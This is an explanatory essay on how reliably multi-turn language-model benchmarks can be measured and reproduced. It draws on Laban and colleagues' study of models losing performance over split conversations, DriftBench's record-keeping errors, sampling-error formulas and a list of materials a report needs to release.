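Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much a model's results vary when it repeats the same task. They took about 600 tasks from existing single-question tests and split each one into pieces for a user to reveal gradually. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers in separate messages.

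The researchers prepared the tasks in four steps:

1. A language model divided the task into separate pieces of information. Tasks with fewer than three pieces were dropped.
2. The model rewrote the pieces as conversational messages, the first of which gave the overall goal.
3. Trial runs put all the pieces into one message, in order and shuffled. A task stayed in only if both versions kept at least 80% of the original score.
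4. The researchers reviewed and edited every task by hand.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The tested model wasn't told that more information was coming. It could attempt an answer at every turn, and only its best attempt counted, which gave it an advantage over a model with a single chance.

The table shows average scores out of 100 across the 15 models, calculated from the paper's results for each model. Two models could not take the summary task.

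| Task | Everything in one message | Split over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72 | 51 |
| Writing database queries | 88 | 36 |
| Calling software tools | 90 | 51 |
| School mathematics | 87 | 60 |
| Writing captions for tables | 36 | 24 |
| Summarising documents | 22 | 14 |

Laban and colleagues report an average fall of 39%. This is the mean of the relative falls for each model and task. The published scores give the same 39%, but not the fall from 90% to 65% stated in the introduction. In the table of results, the average score drops from about 66 to 39. The first version of the paper (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gave the fall as 35% in a figure caption and 39% in its summary.

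Rewording doesn't explain the fall in scores, because models kept 95.1% of their original scores when all the pieces came in one message. Step 3 makes a high figure likely, but it also makes it unlikely that the pieces omitted anything essential.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times with each model in each format. For a task with *N* runs and scores S₁ to S_N, they define:

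average performance = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is the score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between the scores on a good run and a bad one. Both are calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks. When the information was split over several turns, average aptitude fell 15%, from about 76 to 65, and average unreliability rose 112%, from about 24 points to 50.

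When all the information came in one message, strong models were much more reliable than weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an unreliability of 13 points and Llama 3.1 8B had 49. When the information came gradually, the figures were 50 and 56, so most of Gemini's advantage disappeared.

The small loss of aptitude can give too favourable an impression. Four of the six kinds of task are scored as pass or fail. With ten runs and the usual way of calculating percentiles, a task the model passes only twice has an aptitude of 100, the same as one it always passes. Any task it passes two to eight times also has an unreliability of 100, so unreliability will often rise when a model that almost always passed begins to fail sometimes.

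But a lower average doesn't have to mean less reliability. Laban and colleagues illustrate this with ten invented tasks, each run ten times.

| What the model does | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes nine tasks, never passes the tenth | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Always passes six tasks, never passes the other four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Passes nine tasks in six or seven runs out of ten, never passes the tenth | 60 | 90 | 90 |

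The real results were closer to the third row than to the second. Suppose someone repeats a test of 100 tasks, in the same proportions as in the table, running each task once per test. A model like the one in the second row would score exactly 60% every time, while a model like the one in the third would usually score between 51% and 69%.

In a separate experiment with 40 tasks and 20 runs of each, the researchers lowered the temperature to make the models less random, but they were still unreliable. The table shows unreliability in points.

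| Format and temperature | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One message, temperature 1 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| One message, temperature 0 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Several turns, temperature 1 for model and user | 41.0 | 49.8 |
| Several turns, temperature 0 for model and user | 29.7 | 30.5 |

In tests by Laban and colleagues, setting the temperature to zero for both sides of the conversation cut unreliability by 28% and 39%, so their claim that a lower temperature is ineffective in conversations is slightly too strong. But about 30 points of unreliability remained, which they attribute to one early token changing everything after it.

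They also found that models often answered too soon and then relied on their own wrong assumptions. In coding and mathematics, the average score was 30.9 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when that answer came in the last fifth. Models may have waited longer on easier tasks, so this doesn't prove that waiting helps.

Repeating the information helped more clearly. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the pieces came one at a time and 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn. With a full recap at the end it reached 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when everything came in a single message. Laban and colleagues recommend that users collect all their requirements in one message and start a new conversation.

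### How far the finding extends

The effect appeared even when tasks were split into only two messages. In a test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little. That conclusion fits GPT-4o-mini's results better than GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o-mini's unreliability was 45 points with two messages and 56 with eight.

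The effect did not appear in translation, where the user added two sentences at each turn. The model could translate the new sentences without changing its earlier work. The finding therefore applies to tasks where new information can change the whole answer.

The 15 models are also old. Their versions date from March 2024 to April 2025 and include GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* did worse when details came gradually, which supports the finding that average scores fall. This result does not show whether newer models are as unreliable, because measuring reliability requires running the same conversations many times.

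### Models, users and judges that change

Laban and colleagues expect that nobody will be able to repeat their exact experiments once the hosted models are retired. Two of the models were Gemini previews, which Google released ahead of the final versions. For six models with downloadable weights, the paper gives the model's name and where it ran, but not its version. Downloadable weights can remain usable after a hosted service closes, but a later tester would need to know the version to repeat the experiments exactly.

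Besides the model being tested, the benchmark used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user, check whether each reply attempted an answer, and extract the answer for scoring. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o-mini, a replacement could change both the conversations and the scores. On τ-bench, replacing the simulated customer raised one model's score by almost ten points.

A judge's scoring can also change over time, which a tester can check by having it rescore old replies. When Kruthof did this with 49 DriftBench runs, the judges gave 47 the same score and moved the other two by one point. The half-point gap between DriftBench's two judges therefore comes from a difference between them, not from one judge changing over time.

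### DriftBench's records

DriftBench shows how ordinary record-keeping mistakes can affect a result. One was a 1,024-token limit on Gemini 3.1 Pro's restatements of the rules, which cut off 166 of 228 final restatements and put recall at 81.2%. A rerun with a 4,096-token limit corrected recall to 100%. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the correction raised Gemini's knows-but-violates rate from 18.4% to 25.0%. Kruthof could make this correction only because the full sessions had been saved and the model was still available.

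Another 30 runs should not have been in the results. They came from an abandoned trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and raised the total from 2,116 to 2,146. Removing them barely changed Sonnet's rate under the original judge, from 98.8% to 98.7%. Including them also meant that different measures covered different runs, because nine of them counted towards Sonnet's average score but had no usable restatement.

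Missing runs can matter more, because if long or difficult sessions fail more often, the remaining ones may be easier than the full set. In a follow-up in which the user asked for more rigour, 52 of 228 planned runs failed and were never retried. The rate for GPT-5.4 under that pressure comes from only 22 runs.

Kruthof also lost the raw files of a first trial with coding tasks. The replacement trial used eight recovered briefs and two new ones, with judging instructions rebuilt from the paper's description. The first trial had suggested that pressure improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's work. Kruthof does not repeat that claim, because 9 of the model's 20 single replies in the new trial hit the output limit, which lowered the scores that its scores under pressure would be compared with. Without the old files, nobody can check whether the first trial had the same problem.

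### Sampling error over sessions

Even with perfect records, a small test gives an imprecise score. Under pressure, GPT-5.4 failed 6 of 76 DriftBench runs, or 7.9%. Kruthof gives a 95% interval of 3.7% to 16.2%, using Wilson's formula, which works better than a simple margin of error when failures are rare:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 6/76, *n* is 76 and *z* is 1.96. A second set of 76 runs of the same model could easily contain 2 failures (2.6%) or 12 (15.8%).

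The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but each of the 38 briefs appears twice. If a brief is hard for a model, both runs are likely to fail. The effective number of results is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If the two runs of every brief always agreed, ρ would be 1 and there would be only 38 independent results. The interval would then be 2.7% to 20.8%.

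The same formula shows how much a tester can understate the error by treating the replies in a session as independent. A 50-turn test with 200 sessions has 10,000 replies. If the correlation between replies in a session were 0.3, they would carry only as much information as about 640 independent replies. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 3.9 points, but treating every reply as independent would give 1.0. *StateWise* avoids this mistake by resampling whole conversations to calculate its intervals.

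More runs of the same conversations reduce only part of the error. With *K* conversations and *r* runs of each,

variance of the average = (variance between conversations) / K + (variance between runs) / (K × r)

Increasing *r* shrinks only the second term. A hundred runs of DriftBench's 38 briefs would give a precise score for those briefs, but a tester who wants to know about other briefs has to write more briefs.

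### A referee's objections

Missing settings are common enough that referees object to them. In the published reviews of Piętka and Bereta's *A Benchmark for Evaluating Cognitive Reasoning in Modern Language Models*, for example, the first referee found the test of eight models "not reproducible enough" because the manuscript lacked exact model versions, decoding settings, prompt templates and the number of runs.

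Piętka and Bereta replied that they had used default settings and would release the questions and expected answers. They also listed the names of the hosted models and the test dates, and noted that a provider can change a model without changing its name. They called the part of the test that ran on their own computers fully reproducible. *StateWise* gives reason to doubt that, since its scores varied even with a downloadable model and greedy decoding. Reporting only that the settings were defaults is also a weak record, because a later version of the software may have different defaults.

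The referee also wanted repeated trials. Piętka and Bereta had asked each question once, with one chance to correct a wrong answer, because a typical user would do the same. That is a good reason to give the model only two attempts in each trial, but it doesn't rule out running the trial ten times to see how often such a user would succeed. They accepted the lack of repeated trials as a limitation.

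The benchmark clears the context after each interaction, so it doesn't test sessions. Leaving the same details unrecorded would do more damage in a session test, where a single setting can affect every turn.

### What to release

To let other people repeat a session test, a report has to include more than the questions and the final scores.

| What to release | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Every user message, system message and reply, including probes | Other people can rescore the sessions |
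| Model versions, providers, dates, temperature, reasoning settings and output limits | A new run can use the same conditions |
| The versions and instructions of the simulated user and judge | Other people can detect changes in either one |
| A list of planned, failed, repeated and excluded runs | Readers can see what is missing from the results |
| The analysis scripts and each session's scores | Other people can recalculate every figure and interval |

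Much of this is already practical. Kruthof released DriftBench's briefs, prompts, transcripts and scores, along with a list of corrections. The main runs and their scoring cost about $450, so many research groups could afford to repeat them. Laban and colleagues' much larger study cost about $5,000, and its code is publicly available in Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* repository.

Even if everything is released, nobody can rerun the test on a withdrawn model. Other people can use the saved replies to check the old score, but not to find out whether the model would get the same score again. Publishing the conversations also makes it possible for developers to train on them, as with MultiChallenge.

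Repeating a test exactly can't correct a bad measurement either. DriftBench's automatic judging missed most of the clear violations that people found, and rerunning the same files would repeat those misses.
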